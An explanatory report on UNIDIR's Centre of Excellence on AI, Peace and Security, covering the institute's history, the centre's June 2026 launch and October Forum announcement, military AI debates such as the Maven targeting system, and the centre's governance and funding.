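# UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security

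## What is UNIDIR, and what counts as military AI?

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), based in Geneva, studies disarmament, arms control and international security. It is part of the UN but runs its own research. It advises governments but does not negotiate for them or make binding rules. On 17 June 2026 it launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. UNIDIR's web page *Artificial intelligence* describes the centre as an "umbrella platform" for research, dialogue and capacity-building (training, advice and tools that help governments take part in negotiations and carry out policies). In October 2026, in New York, UNIDIR announced that it was opening the centre's Forum, a consultative body for governments, companies, international organisations, academia and civil society. Some news coverage presented this announcement as the launch of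 a new UN initiative on military AI, although the centre had launched about four months earlier and UNIDIR had existed for 46 years.

### An autonomous institute inside the UN

France's president proposed the institute at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978, according to a United Nations account of the institute's history. In resolution 34/83 M, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to set it up. A later resolution, *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (UN General Assembly, 2024), dates that request to 11 December 1979. UNIDIR opened in Geneva in October 1980, at first as an interim arrangement within the UN Institute for Training and Research, according to a United Nations report (1984) on the draft statute.

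In 1982 the UN General Assembly decided, in resolution 37/99 K, that UNIDIR should work as an autonomous institution. The Assembly sent back the first draft of UNIDIR's statute in 1983, after its budget advisers found the financial provisions too vague, and approved a revised text on 17 December 1984 as resolution 39/148 H. The UN's record for the General Assembly's *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (1984) lists the vote as 141 to 1, with 3 abstentions. The statute took effect on 1 January 1985.

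In 1984 the UN General Assembly gave the institute four tasks: to supply fuller data on security and disarmament, to promote informed participation by all states in disarmament efforts, to assist ongoing negotiations with "objective and factual studies and analyses", and to do longer-term research that might prompt new negotiations. These tasks are all research and advice. They give UNIDIR no power to negotiate, inspect or set rules, so its guidelines bind no government unless governments turn them into law. The drafters had mainly nuclear weapons in mind, but their wording, "disarmament and related problems, particularly international security issues", is broad enough to cover AI.

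The director may also set up ad hoc consultative bodies and arrange to exchange services with governments and with public and private agencies. These powers look wide enough to cover a Forum that companies can join, with no new vote by governments, although the institute's board must approve the annual work programme.

UNIDIR's autonomy means freedom from government instructions more than freedom from the UN. Its statute bars the director and staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government or any authority outside the UN, but they are still UN officials, and the institute shares the UN's legal status, privileges and immunities. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting the institute's board. Robin Geiss has held the post since April 2021, according to UNIDIR. The board, called the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, sets directives for the institute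 and adopts its yearly programme and budget. The Secretary-General also chooses the board's 15 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Governments have influence through their voluntary contributions, which supply most of the institute's money.

How much autonomy UNIDIR will keep is undecided. The UN80 Initiative, the Secretary-General's efficiency drive, has led to calls for UNIDIR to work more closely with UNODA. In UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), the director offered closer "strategic alignment" while keeping the "essential autonomy" of the statute. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) refers instead to closer "strategic integration", with the institute's "research independence" preserved. Research independence is narrower than autonomy, because an institute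 can keep control of its findings but lose control of its staff or budget. Any change to the statute would need a decision of the General Assembly.

UNIDIR is separate from the other bodies that deal with disarmament at the UN. UNODA is part of the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, and its job is to support "multilateral negotiations and deliberations", according to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). In the General Assembly's First Committee, all member states debate and vote on disarmament resolutions each autumn in New York before the resolutions go to the full Assembly. Governments that have joined a treaty such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can negotiate new law at its meetings, for instance a further protocol on a particular kind of weapon.

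The First Committee formally considers UNIDIR's work about every five years, according to UNIDIR (2020). UNODA, not UNIDIR, organised the informal exchanges on military AI, a meeting of governments and others in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The meeting can be mistaken for a UNIDIR event because UNIDIR launched its centre in the same city on the final day.

### What military AI covers

Governments and engineers define AI in many ways. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term for computing techniques that let machines solve problems that once required human thought, such as interpreting an image or a sentence. Military AI, or "AI in the military domain" in UN texts, is armed forces' use of these techniques for any purpose. Much of it has little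 to do with firing weapons. When the Secretary-General asked governments for their views on the subject, they named uses including logistics, training, cyber defence and peacekeeping.

The hard questions concern a smaller number of uses, and they differ by use. With a decision-support system, the question is how much human approval is worth when software has prepared the decision. With an autonomous weapon, no human approves the particular target. AI in nuclear early warning could help start a war even though it neither picks targets nor fires weapons.

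### Decision support: the Maven Smart System

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human commander. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported that US forces used it in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons to attack them.

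The work began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have software sort through drone footage and pick out possible militant hideouts. The system now merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It then finds the friendly unit in the best position to strike a given target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. With the combined system, commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. At US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, Claude is one part of the larger Maven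 system, according to Defense One (2026), which corrected some press accounts that had treated Claude as the targeting system itself.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described commanders using Maven to identify a target and select the force to strike it by clicking on a screen. Officers supposedly review every target before anyone orders a strike. By this description, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides whether to act on its recommendations.

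It is unclear whether that person has time to do more than agree. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is roughly one every four minutes around the clock. Al-Monitor (2026) cited an estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These figures cover the whole campaign and don't measure how many of the targets came from Maven or how long anyone spent on each. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the system had performed, and Stanley's favourable account came in a speech at Palantir's own conference.

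Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Critics of the campaign have pointed mainly to the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, where a US cruise missile killed more than 170 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. AI's part in that strike is unclear. According to Klare's summary of Central Command's preliminary assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school, and it was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Both accounts could be true, because software that uses an outdated map can list a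 school as a military site, and an officer who checks the listing against the same map will not see the error.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear early warning

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that a crew sends over an area to strike any vehicle matching a stored profile. The crew chooses the place, time and profile, but nobody looks at the particular vehicle before the strike. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. The dispute is over whether they can do so under these conditions and who is accountable for a mistake. Governments in the CCW talks agree that humans must remain responsible, but they have not agreed on which weapons to prohibit or, as Bruun and colleagues report, on how to define them.

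Companies also distinguish between decision support and autonomous weapons. Anthropic supplied its model for Maven but refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Klare reported that by May 2026 the company had lost its work for the US military because of that refusal, and the Pentagon was turning to others, including OpenAI.

A nuclear early-warning system takes readings from satellites and radars and gives an alert if another country seems to have launched missiles. AI might help to separate real launches from false alarms faster than a human crew could. It might also produce a false alarm that nobody could explain in the few minutes leaders would have to respond.

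The usual proposal for AI and nuclear weapons is a pledge that humans will make any decision to use the weapons. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres in 2025 urged all nuclear-armed states to agree to this, and that numerous participants in the informal exchanges took the same position. Such a pledge does little about errors in early warning, because a president who orders a launch in response to a false alert has still kept it.

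### Why the debate widened

For about a decade, governments' discussions of AI in war were almost entirely about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues say the discussion broadened in 2023, the year the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits outside the UN on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the end of 2024, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI in areas other than autonomous weapons.

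One reason for the change is the definition of an autonomous weapon, which excludes systems in which an officer approves each strike, however little the officer adds. Yet the concerns that governments sent to the Secretary-General, including shorter times for targeting decisions, loss of human control and unintended escalation, apply to these systems too. In many of the replies, governments put the risks highest where AI supports decisions to use force. The CCW talks also deal mainly with humanitarian law, which leaves little room to discuss the danger that faster decisions on both sides will turn a crisis into a war.

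The armed forces of China, Russia, Ukraine, the UK and the United States now use AI for targeting, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI. The debate had begun to widen three years before the war in Iran, so the war cannot explain that change, but it gave diplomats a case to argue over, and Maven came up at the informal exchanges in June 2026. The labels remain unsettled. Klare called Maven a decision-support program in May 2026 but an automatic targeting system in his account of the June meeting. The first label fits better as long as officers actually review the targets.

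In 2024, 73 states sent the Secretary-General their views on autonomous weapons. A year later, only 31 member states did so on the rest of military AI. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that states have more capacity, or at least more developed positions, on autonomous weapons. Helping states that lack a position on military AI to form one is part of the task the General Assembly gave UNIDIR in 1984, which was to promote informed participation by all states.

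## What was launched in June 2026, and what was added in October?

The centre launched in June 2026 and gave a permanent home to AI work that UNIDIR had been doing for several years. In October, UNIDIR announced the Forum, which is one part of the centre. The two are easy to confuse because the Associated Press reported the October announcement as a new UN initiative.

### The launch in Geneva

UNIDIR launched the centre on 17 June 2026 at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The day began with a breakfast briefing that UNIDIR held jointly with Switzerland and Pakistan and called a "pre-launch". In its programme for the briefing, UNIDIR (2026) gave seven minutes to remarks on the centre's role by Reto Wollenmann of the Swiss foreign ministry and Husham Ahmed of Pakistan's mission to the UN, and five minutes to the Forum and how states and others could use it to engage with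 the centre. UNIDIR also asked for expressions of interest in joining. The Forum was therefore already planned at the launch, four months before the announcement in New York.

The formal launch was a one-hour reception that evening in the delegates' restaurant. UNIDIR (2026) invited diplomats, UN agencies and Geneva institutions that work on AI and security, and listed the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel and some of the centre's "founding partners" as speakers. The institute announced the launch the same day in an interview with its director, Robin Geiss, and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads its Security and Technology Programme. UNIDIR's board met in New York a week later and, according to the United Nations, "took note" of the launch. In UN usage that phrase signals neither approval nor disapproval, but it confirms that the centre existed by the end of June.

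Two other meetings took place at almost the same time. UNODA's informal exchanges, which Klare called the first such gathering under UN auspices, ended on 17 June, and UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics opened the next morning. Two weeks earlier, UNIDIR (2026) had said in a press release that the conference would "mark the launch" of the centre, which leaves the launch date ambiguous by a day. The schedule was practical because delegates in Geneva for the government talks could stay for the reception and the conference.

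The launch was public at the time. Digital Watch, a Geneva-based service that follows digital policy, covered the morning briefing in *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026). As a specialist outlet, it has far fewer readers than a news agency.

### What UNIDIR set the centre up to do

In the launch interview, UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss said that officials and experts discuss AI in separate meetings on arms control, human rights, development and digital policy, and that these groups seldom connect. He saw this, rather than a lack of effort, as the problem with AI governance. His stated goal was better coordination, stronger capacity and more informed discussion, and he ruled out a "single, unified framework". That aim is modest given the talk of global governance around the launch, and it suits an institute that has no power to make rules.

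Persi Paoli also argued that many of the most advanced practices for testing AI, managing its risks and holding people accountable for it come from outside the security field, and he wanted the centre to bring them into it. For example, a civilian software company may have a good procedure for finding out how a model fails on unfamiliar data. A defence ministry about to buy targeting software needs a similar procedure, but its officials may never meet the company's engineers.

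On the centre's web page, UNIDIR (2026) calls it a "global, permanent platform" and divides its work into three pillars:

- Knowledge covers research and foresight, including early warning of new risks and the collection of good practices.
- Dialogue covers expert meetings and exchanges among governments, industry, academia and civil society, partly to keep discussion going between summits and UN meetings.
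- Action covers training, guidance and toolkits that help governments carry out what they have agreed.

The General Assembly created UNIDIR to do research, and the centre's dialogue and training can both be read as ways of promoting informed participation by all states. Guidance on carrying out policies goes a little further than the four tasks of 1984, which dealt mostly with studies and negotiations. The centre is permanent in that UNIDIR has set no end date for it, but the institute depends on voluntary contributions and cannot promise that the money will continue.

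The work covers three subject areas. The first is military AI, including command and control, autonomous weapons, user interface design and compliance with international law. The second, which UNIDIR calls "AI and global security", covers peace operations, crisis management, cyber operations, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction. The third covers governance questions that apply to both of the others, such as standards, testing, transparency, data, human rights and dual-use (civilian and military) technology.

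So military AI is only one of the centre's three subjects. The centre also covers AI-generated videos that inflame a conflict and chatbots that help someone make a biological weapon, even if no army is involved. UNIDIR still gives military AI the most prominence. On the same page, Geiss asks, "are we going to let machines target and kill humans?"

Persi Paoli's first research priorities were agentic AI (which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision), the spread of dangerous capabilities, and the security effects of AI in fields from cyber to biology. He also promised closer contact with industry, guidance for governments writing national strategies on AI and defence, and a lexicon of AI terms so that diplomats and engineers can check that they mean the same thing by the same word.

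On the centre's page, UNIDIR also says it intends the centre to complement existing AI initiatives by providing continuity between processes that have an end date and by making it easier for developing countries to take part. Continuity is the more distinctive offer. Summits are brief and a UN process runs only for as long as its resolution provides, but a research institute can keep the same staff working on the same problem in between.

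### What the centre inherited

Geiss said that the centre "consolidates and scales" what UNIDIR was already doing. Under the centre's name, UNIDIR's website lists the Global Conference, a network called the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), the Industry Framework for companies that make military AI, and an online AI, Peace and Security Portal. The first three began before June 2026. The portal appears to succeed the AI Policy Portal, which UNIDIR was already running in 2025.

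RAISE dates from 2024. According to UNIDIR (2026), people tended to discuss AI in security either as a matter of international law and norms or as a matter of technical design and company policy, rarely as both, and RAISE was meant to help overcome this split. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* shows the range of people involved. It records a workshop moderated by Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher. The speakers included an expert from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an Indonesian naval commander, a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Michael Karimian of Microsoft, who was involved in RAISE.

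The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics grew out of this network in March 2025. More than 500 people attended in Geneva over two days and another 6,000 followed online, making it the best-attended event in UNIDIR's history. Shortly before the conference, Abowitz and Afina (2025) argued in *A Landmark Forum for AI Governance in Security and Defence* for shared understandings and standards that cross national borders. The "forum" in their title is the conference, not the centre's Forum, whose opening UNIDIR announced 19 months after the conference.

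The 2025 conference fell before the deadline for governments and others to send the Secretary-General their views on military AI, so participants could use what they heard in their submissions. The tone was anxious. In *Secretary-General's message to the Inaugural Global Conference on "AI, Security and Ethics"*, Guterres described recent conflicts as "alarming testing grounds" for AI that defied international humanitarian law. Global Issues' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025) quoted a chief executive who thought nobody wanted to address the practical problem of policing international rules. Moses Khanyile of Stellenbosch University in South Africa said universities had a "supreme responsibility" to protect ethical values, and a speaker from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted future developers to understand what they were building. Training and ethics may well make developers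 more careful, but they do not solve the enforcement problem the chief executive raised.

UNIDIR held the second conference on 18–19 June 2026 under RAISE, with Microsoft as co-sponsor. The first day covered technology and the second covered governance, with two themes each. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) drew on submissions from around the world. Much of it was short presentations, including 16 "lightning talks" of about five minutes each, and it also had half-hour sessions, panels, posters and demonstrations.

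The opening theme covered the basics of the technology, including what "bias" means in different professions. Ulysse Richard of UNODA said that when a decision-support system acts as an agent, remembering earlier tasks and changing its own priorities, a rule that puts a human at one fixed point in the process may no longer give that person control. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Diplomatic Academy asked whether machine analysis can reduce harm to civilians. The afternoon covered uses of AI, from attacks on the software that interprets satellite images to AI tools for the mental health of soldiers and veterans. Michael Adams of Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, gave a demonstration on AI governance.

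On the second day, investors discussed their role in governing the technology. A panel on how international norms reach industry brought together Microsoft, the UN human rights office and two European defence companies, Helsing and Kongsberg. Other speakers covered places and subjects that get less attention. Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry spoke about national strategies, Ashlie Robinson of the Jamaica Artificial Intelligence Association discussed the risks to small island states, and two researchers discussed deepfakes of prisoners of war. The last theme was the future, with sessions on norms between the United States and China and on AI's links to other fields of disarmament.

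Serving diplomats from Russia, Brazil, Egypt, France, South Korea and China sat on the closing panels. This is an unusually wide group for a meeting on the subject, and it supports UNIDIR's description of itself as a neutral host. Many speakers came from American companies and universities, but the agenda listed no US government official. The United States used AI to help select targets on a large scale in the Iran war, so the absence of its officials limited what people could learn from the conference about official thinking on such systems.

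Microsoft's role also calls for some caution. The company co-sponsored the event, and its employee Karimian was involved in RAISE and sat on the panel about industry's responsibilities. Companies know things about their products that diplomats need to learn, so it would be odd to leave them out. But they also have a commercial interest in how strict the rules are, and it is better for a sponsor's role to be visible, as it was here.

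Attendance figures for the 2025 and 2026 conferences cannot be compared directly. The 2025 figure counted participants, while UNIDIR reports that the 2026 conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide", about 50 times as many. "Reached" could include people who only saw a post or a short video.

### The announcement in New York

In October 2026 UNIDIR promoted the centre in New York, where disarmament diplomats from every region had gathered for the First Committee's session. In its programme for the session, UNIDIR (2026) planned events to "present" the centre, which already existed, as well as events on national AI strategies, the Industry Framework and the new lexicon.

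Geiss spoke at a UN press conference on Tuesday 20 October. Edith Lederer of the Associated Press reported his remarks that evening in a story ABC News ran as *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). She wrote that UNIDIR's initiative would launch on Thursday, 22 October, "establishing the first international forum for key players" to try to tackle military uses of AI. Further down, she explained that UNIDIR had set up the centre "this summer" and that the new forum would be part of it. Readers who saw only the headline and the first few lines would have thought that the UN was starting work on military AI that week.

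The word "first" is doubtful. In the story, the phrase is the reporter's and not a quotation from Geiss, and by then governments had held REAIM summits since 2023 and the informal exchanges in June. On the centre's page, UNIDIR makes the narrower claim that "no single forum provides comprehensive, continuous coverage" of what AI means for security, which could be true even if other forums exist.

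Lederer also wrote that Geiss was "vague on exactly what the initiative will do". Geiss said that the Forum would bring together "actors from every relevant sector and all over the world", which doesn't explain what they will do. He was clearer about why he thought it was needed, warning that the room for human judgment was shrinking, including in decisions about nuclear weapons. He said AI was entering so many military tasks, such as early warning and reconnaissance, that it was hard to tell when people would lose control. He also took some encouragement from a September proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for AI safety problems, since it suggested that concern about AI crossed political divides.

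Some of the other projects Geiss described were not entirely new. UNIDIR had launched a proposal for a framework for responsible industry behaviour at the REAIM summit in February, and Geiss said it would consult defence companies, software developers and investors on the framework that week. Another initiative, on the misuse of AI by armed groups, covered a newer topic. Geiss said such groups already use AI to help plan and carry out operations and to manage supplies.

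That week UNIDIR also delivered what Persi Paoli had promised in June. On 19 October it published the strategy guidance, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI in Security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which sets out technical, legal and political points for governments to consider. An event on the lexicon followed on 23 October. The October programme therefore looks much more like the first output of an existing centre than the start of a new UN effort.

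The Associated Press story appeared two days before the Forum's planned launch on 22 October, so it shows what UNIDIR intended but does not confirm that the launch took place. On the centre's page, UNIDIR invites people to join the Forum, but the page has no list of members, account of a launch event or agreed statement. A consultative body can open without any of these, but UNIDIR's plans for the Forum are much better documented than anything the Forum has done.

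### Joining the Forum and taking part

UNIDIR asks only that Forum participants be "committed to engaging on key issues in AI, peace and security". The published condition does not require companies to change their products or governments to support a treaty. The centre's page has an invitation to join, and at the June briefing UNIDIR took expressions of interest from people who wanted to take part or offer other support.

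Forum members can exchange views, make contacts and look for ways to work together. UNIDIR also wants their perspectives to inform the centre's work. For example, a foreign ministry with no AI specialists might use the Forum to question engineers about a system it has been asked to take a position on. A human rights group might raise a concern directly with the company that makes the system.

The published terms describe the Forum as consultative and give its members no vote. UNIDIR leads and manages the centre, and a separate advisory council supplies expert input. Even if every Forum member agreed on a rule for military AI, the rule would bind nobody until governments adopted it elsewhere.

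Companies and governments that would stay away from a negotiation may be willing to join the Forum because its discussions commit them to nothing, and these may be the ones whose practices matter most. The lack of commitments also leaves the Forum with little leverage over a member that takes part but changes nothing. Although joining shows only a willingness to talk, a company could present its membership as a sign of responsibility.

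The Forum is also hard to distinguish from RAISE. Both are part of the centre and bring together people from government, industry and research. As described, the main difference is that RAISE began as a network of experts, while the Forum is open to any committed stakeholder. The Forum's advantage over the Global Conference is time, since the conference lasts two days and UNIDIR presents the Forum as a means of continuous engagement. Whether it provides that will depend on how often members meet and what they are asked to do, which the public description does not specify.

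### The six-month event

On 18 November 2026, UNIDIR published a page for an event called "Six months into UNIDIR's Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security". Its calendar dates the event to 20 November, when the centre was just over five months old. UNIDIR (2026) described the event as a look at the centre's "progress, activities and opportunities for engagement". Because UNIDIR was reporting on its own centre and inviting people to get involved, the event was closer to a progress update than an independent review. It also came too early to reveal much about the Forum, which had been open for about four weeks if UNIDIR kept to its October schedule.

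## Who runs the centre, and who pays for it?

UNIDIR runs the centre and pays for its own work mostly with voluntary contributions from governments and the European Union. The institute's accounts list every donor and the amount given but have no separate line for the centre, so outsiders cannot tell what it costs or how much each supporter pays towards it.

### The council and the team

On the centre's page, UNIDIR says that it leads and manages the centre, takes expert input from an advisory council and consults the Forum. It does not name the council's members there, explain how it chooses them or commit to following their advice. The names would be useful because engineers from defence companies would probably give different advice from humanitarian lawyers. Without the names, readers also cannot check whether any members work for organisations that fund UNIDIR.

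The council, as UNIDIR describes it, can only advise. A separate body, the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, controls UNIDIR's programme and budget and can therefore change what the centre does.

In November 2026 the centre's page listed a team of eight besides the director, Robin Geiss. Most of them came from UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which also works on cybersecurity and quantum computing. The programme is the institute's largest, with 20.5 of UNIDIR's 77 full-time positions in 2025. Giacomo Persi Paoli headed it in June and set out the centre's priorities in UNIDIR's launch interview. By November the page listed an acting head, with no reason given for the change.

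Most researchers in the Security and Technology Programme are contractors, who held 16 of its 20.5 positions in 2025. UNIDIR hires them through another UN body, the Office for Project Services, because this costs less than a UN staff contract. It keeps staff contracts for programme heads, their deputies and core institutional posts.

UNIDIR sets contractors' salaries in US dollars and does not adjust them for exchange rates, so researchers who live in Geneva lose spending power when the dollar falls against the Swiss franc. The institute gave small annual rises from 2023 to 2025 but had not budgeted for one in 2026. In his 2026 report, the director acknowledged that this makes it harder to keep "the best talent". The difficulty is probably greater in AI, where researchers can find well-paid work in industry.

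### Where the money comes from

UNIDIR's revenue fell from $14.3 million in 2024 to $12.7 million in 2025. Voluntary contributions made up $11.1 million of the 2025 total, or about 87 per cent. The UN's regular budget, which member states fund through compulsory dues, supplied about $786,000, or 6 per cent. The rest came from other UN offices and funds, investments and miscellaneous income. *Funding and support*, a UNIDIR page for possible donors, gives a lower figure of $12 million, which leaves out the investment and miscellaneous income.

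The regular-budget money pays for very little research. In 2025 nearly all of it went on the director's and executive officer's posts. The rest covered quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups and three events in countries outside the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich states. The centre's researchers therefore depend on voluntary contributions.

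The European Union was the largest donor in 2025, with $2.03 million, followed by Germany with $1.97 million. Switzerland, Norway and Italy each gave between $920,000 and $953,000. Together these five supplied about 60 per cent of voluntary contributions before refunds. Pakistan, which co-hosted the centre's pre-launch briefing with Switzerland, gave $5,000.

None of these sums is marked as funding for the centre. UNIDIR mentioned "founding partners" in its invitation to the launch reception but did not name them. The centre's page has supporters' logos, but these do not show how much each supporter gave or on what terms.

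In the first three months of 2026, shortly before the launch, the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva made a new contribution of $1.2 million to UNIDIR, more than any other donor except the European Union in that period. UNIDIR's accounts do not state the purpose of the money, and no public document connects it to the centre. According to Kindora's *FAIG Project Funding for International Geneva Adaptation*, a third-party listing, the foundation supports projects carried out from Geneva that go beyond an organisation's regular activities. A new centre in Geneva could qualify, as could many other projects.

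### The five-power funding statement

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in October described the centre and then reported that, according to Geiss, "it received funding from all five major nuclear powers" (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Read literally, "it" is the centre. But UNIDIR makes nearly the same claim about the whole institute on its funding page and in the director's report, where it says that all five gave money in 2025 for the fourth year running.

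The donor lists support the claim about the institute. They also show how small most of the contributions were:

| Donor | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $388,085 | $191,436 |
| France | $201,266 | none listed |
| United States | $149,589 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| China | $20,000 | none listed |

The five together gave about $859,000 in 2025, less than half of what Germany gave alone. UNIDIR also refunded $299,830 to the United States that year, twice the new American contribution. The accounts include no explanation for the refund, which would be routine if it returned unspent money from an earlier grant.

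The claim is unconfirmed for the centre. By the end of March 2026, only three of the five had contributed that year, although UNIDIR expected more from France. All five may still have supported the centre indirectly, since a government's general contribution could help pay for AI work. More likely, Geiss was repeating the institute's usual statement about its donors, which was then reported as being about the centre.

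### Does donor money threaten its independence?

A donor can influence an institute without changing its findings, by choosing which questions it has the money to study. In 2025 donors to UNIDIR restricted 44 per cent of their money to particular purposes and another 49 per cent, more loosely, to programmes. UNIDIR could spend only the remaining 7 per cent as it wished. A government that uses AI for targeting might, for example, pay for a study of how to test such systems, while no donor pays for a study of whether to prohibit some of them. The testing study could be honest, and UNIDIR's research as a whole would still suit that government.

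In its 2024 report to the General Assembly, UNIDIR warned that unstable voluntary funding and yearly declines in unearmarked money were a risk to its "autonomy and sustainability". It had already reported in 2014 that donors earmarked about 85 per cent of its annual income for specific projects and that only a handful of states had traditionally paid. It now has many more donors, and the tightly earmarked share of its funding fell from 59 per cent in 2024 to 44 per cent in 2025. Most of the shift was to loosely earmarked money, and the unearmarked share rose only from 5 to 7 per cent.

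Company money is a greater concern because the centre is also writing guidance on how companies should behave. Microsoft, a co-sponsor of the 2026 conference, gave UNIDIR $250,000 in 2025. That was more than France, the United States, Russia or China gave, though only about 2 per cent of all voluntary contributions. UNIDIR says on its funding page that it actively seeks money from the private sector. In an April appeal for the 2026 conference, UNIDIR (2026) set no minimum contribution and offered to show donors' logos on the event's web page. It said the money would support participation, accessibility, publicity and follow-up. These are reasonable uses, but a company benefits from appearing beside the UN at a meeting on ethics even if it has no say over the programme.

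UNIDIR has several protections against this besides its statute's ban on instructions from governments. Its board receives financial updates twice a year. UNIDIR publishes each donor's contribution to the dollar, and no donor supplied more than 18 per cent of voluntary contributions in 2025. The regular budget pays the director's salary, so Geiss does not depend on a donor for his post.

The variety of donors also helps protect UNIDIR's independence. A report slanted to please the United States might cost it money from Russia or China, and vice versa. This protection is weaker on subjects where rivals agree, and the United States and Russia have both voted against General Assembly resolutions on military AI. Their combined contributions were only about 2 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue in 2025, so it could afford to lose the money. Losing its claim to support from all five permanent members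 of the Security Council might hurt more, since UNIDIR uses that claim to show that it is impartial.

Geiss has been willing to disagree with donors in public. At his press conference on 20 October, he called for a legally binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, according to *BM'den askeri yapay zekanın düzenlenmesi için bağlayıcı anlaşma yapılması çağrısı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. This is limited evidence of independence, because Guterres had already taken the same position, which made it safer for the head of a UN institute to repeat. The speech is also weak evidence about which studies went without funding. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) covers the same press conference and describes UNIDIR as the UN's "independent disarmament research institute", but the article came from the UN's news service.

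UNIDIR's main answer to the problem is to ask for more money from the UN regular budget and for multi-year contributions with few or no restrictions on their use. A UN assessment in December 2024 found that the regular budget should cover five more posts, including a deputy director and three programme heads. Paying for these posts from the regular budget would protect senior researchers in the way it now protects the director. It would do less for the centre's contractors. The public would still not know who sits on the advisory council or what the centre's supporters have paid for, though UNIDIR could publish both without new money.

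The evidence does not show that a donor has changed the centre's findings. The more realistic danger is that UNIDIR will gradually come to study the questions donors like and postpone the others.

### What "permanent" can mean

UNIDIR called the centre a "permanent platform" when it announced the pre-launch briefing, and it still describes the centre as permanent on the centre's page. The centre has no closing date, but UNIDIR's donors may give less next year or nothing at all.

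UNIDIR (2025) reported a record number of donors for 2024 but warned of growing financial pressure. Its revenue fell by 11 per cent in 2025, although it still had 44 donors, the second-highest number in its history. Spending rose slightly to $13.6 million, and UNIDIR covered the shortfall of about $900,000 with money carried over from earlier years.

The outlook for 2026 was better. By the end of March, UNIDIR had received $8.7 million in voluntary contributions, two-thirds of what it expected for the year, and it forecast income and spending of about $14 million each. It would need $16.9 million for its more ambitious plans.

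The forecast for 2027 is much worse, with income of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million. That deficit would reduce UNIDIR's balance from $10.6 million to $6.4 million. A second deficit of the same size would leave about $2.2 million, close to the minimum reserve that UNIDIR wants to keep. The forecast is deliberately cautious, and new contributions could improve it. Still, UNIDIR has warned that it may have to make further savings in 2027, the centre's first full calendar year.

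The UN's cash shortage makes matters worse, though less than it would for a body that depends on the regular budget. The Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation (2026), a Swedish foundation that studies the UN, reported that the United States intended to pay a significant part of its 2026 dues only if the Secretary-General carried out nine "quick win" reforms. UNIDIR received its 2025 regular-budget money in full, but only late in the year. For 2026 it has asked for an exemption from a wider UN cut of 20 per cent.

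The cut would be about $157,000, just over 1 per cent of UNIDIR's revenue. But it would leave $629,000 for the director's and executive officer's posts, which together cost $719,000 in 2025, and nothing for briefings. UNIDIR would have to find part of one of those salaries elsewhere, and the cut would weaken one of its protections against donor influence.

UNIDIR has publicly welcomed the UN80 reform, writing in its February outlook that the initiative "rightly demands" that the institute ask how to make the best use of its resources (UNIDIR, 2026). In 2025 it stopped creating posts, shortened contracts for vacant ones and limited travel to essential trips. It has also left the post of deputy director empty to save money and is reconsidering where its staff should work. If UN80 leads to a closer union with UNODA, the centre could gain a steadier administrative home but lose some freedom to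 choose its research.

The centre is less fragile than a project with one sponsor because it brings together work UNIDIR was already doing and can draw on the institute's largest programme. A shortage of money would therefore probably shrink it before closing it. UNIDIR could keep the name, website and annual conference for years while employing fewer researchers.

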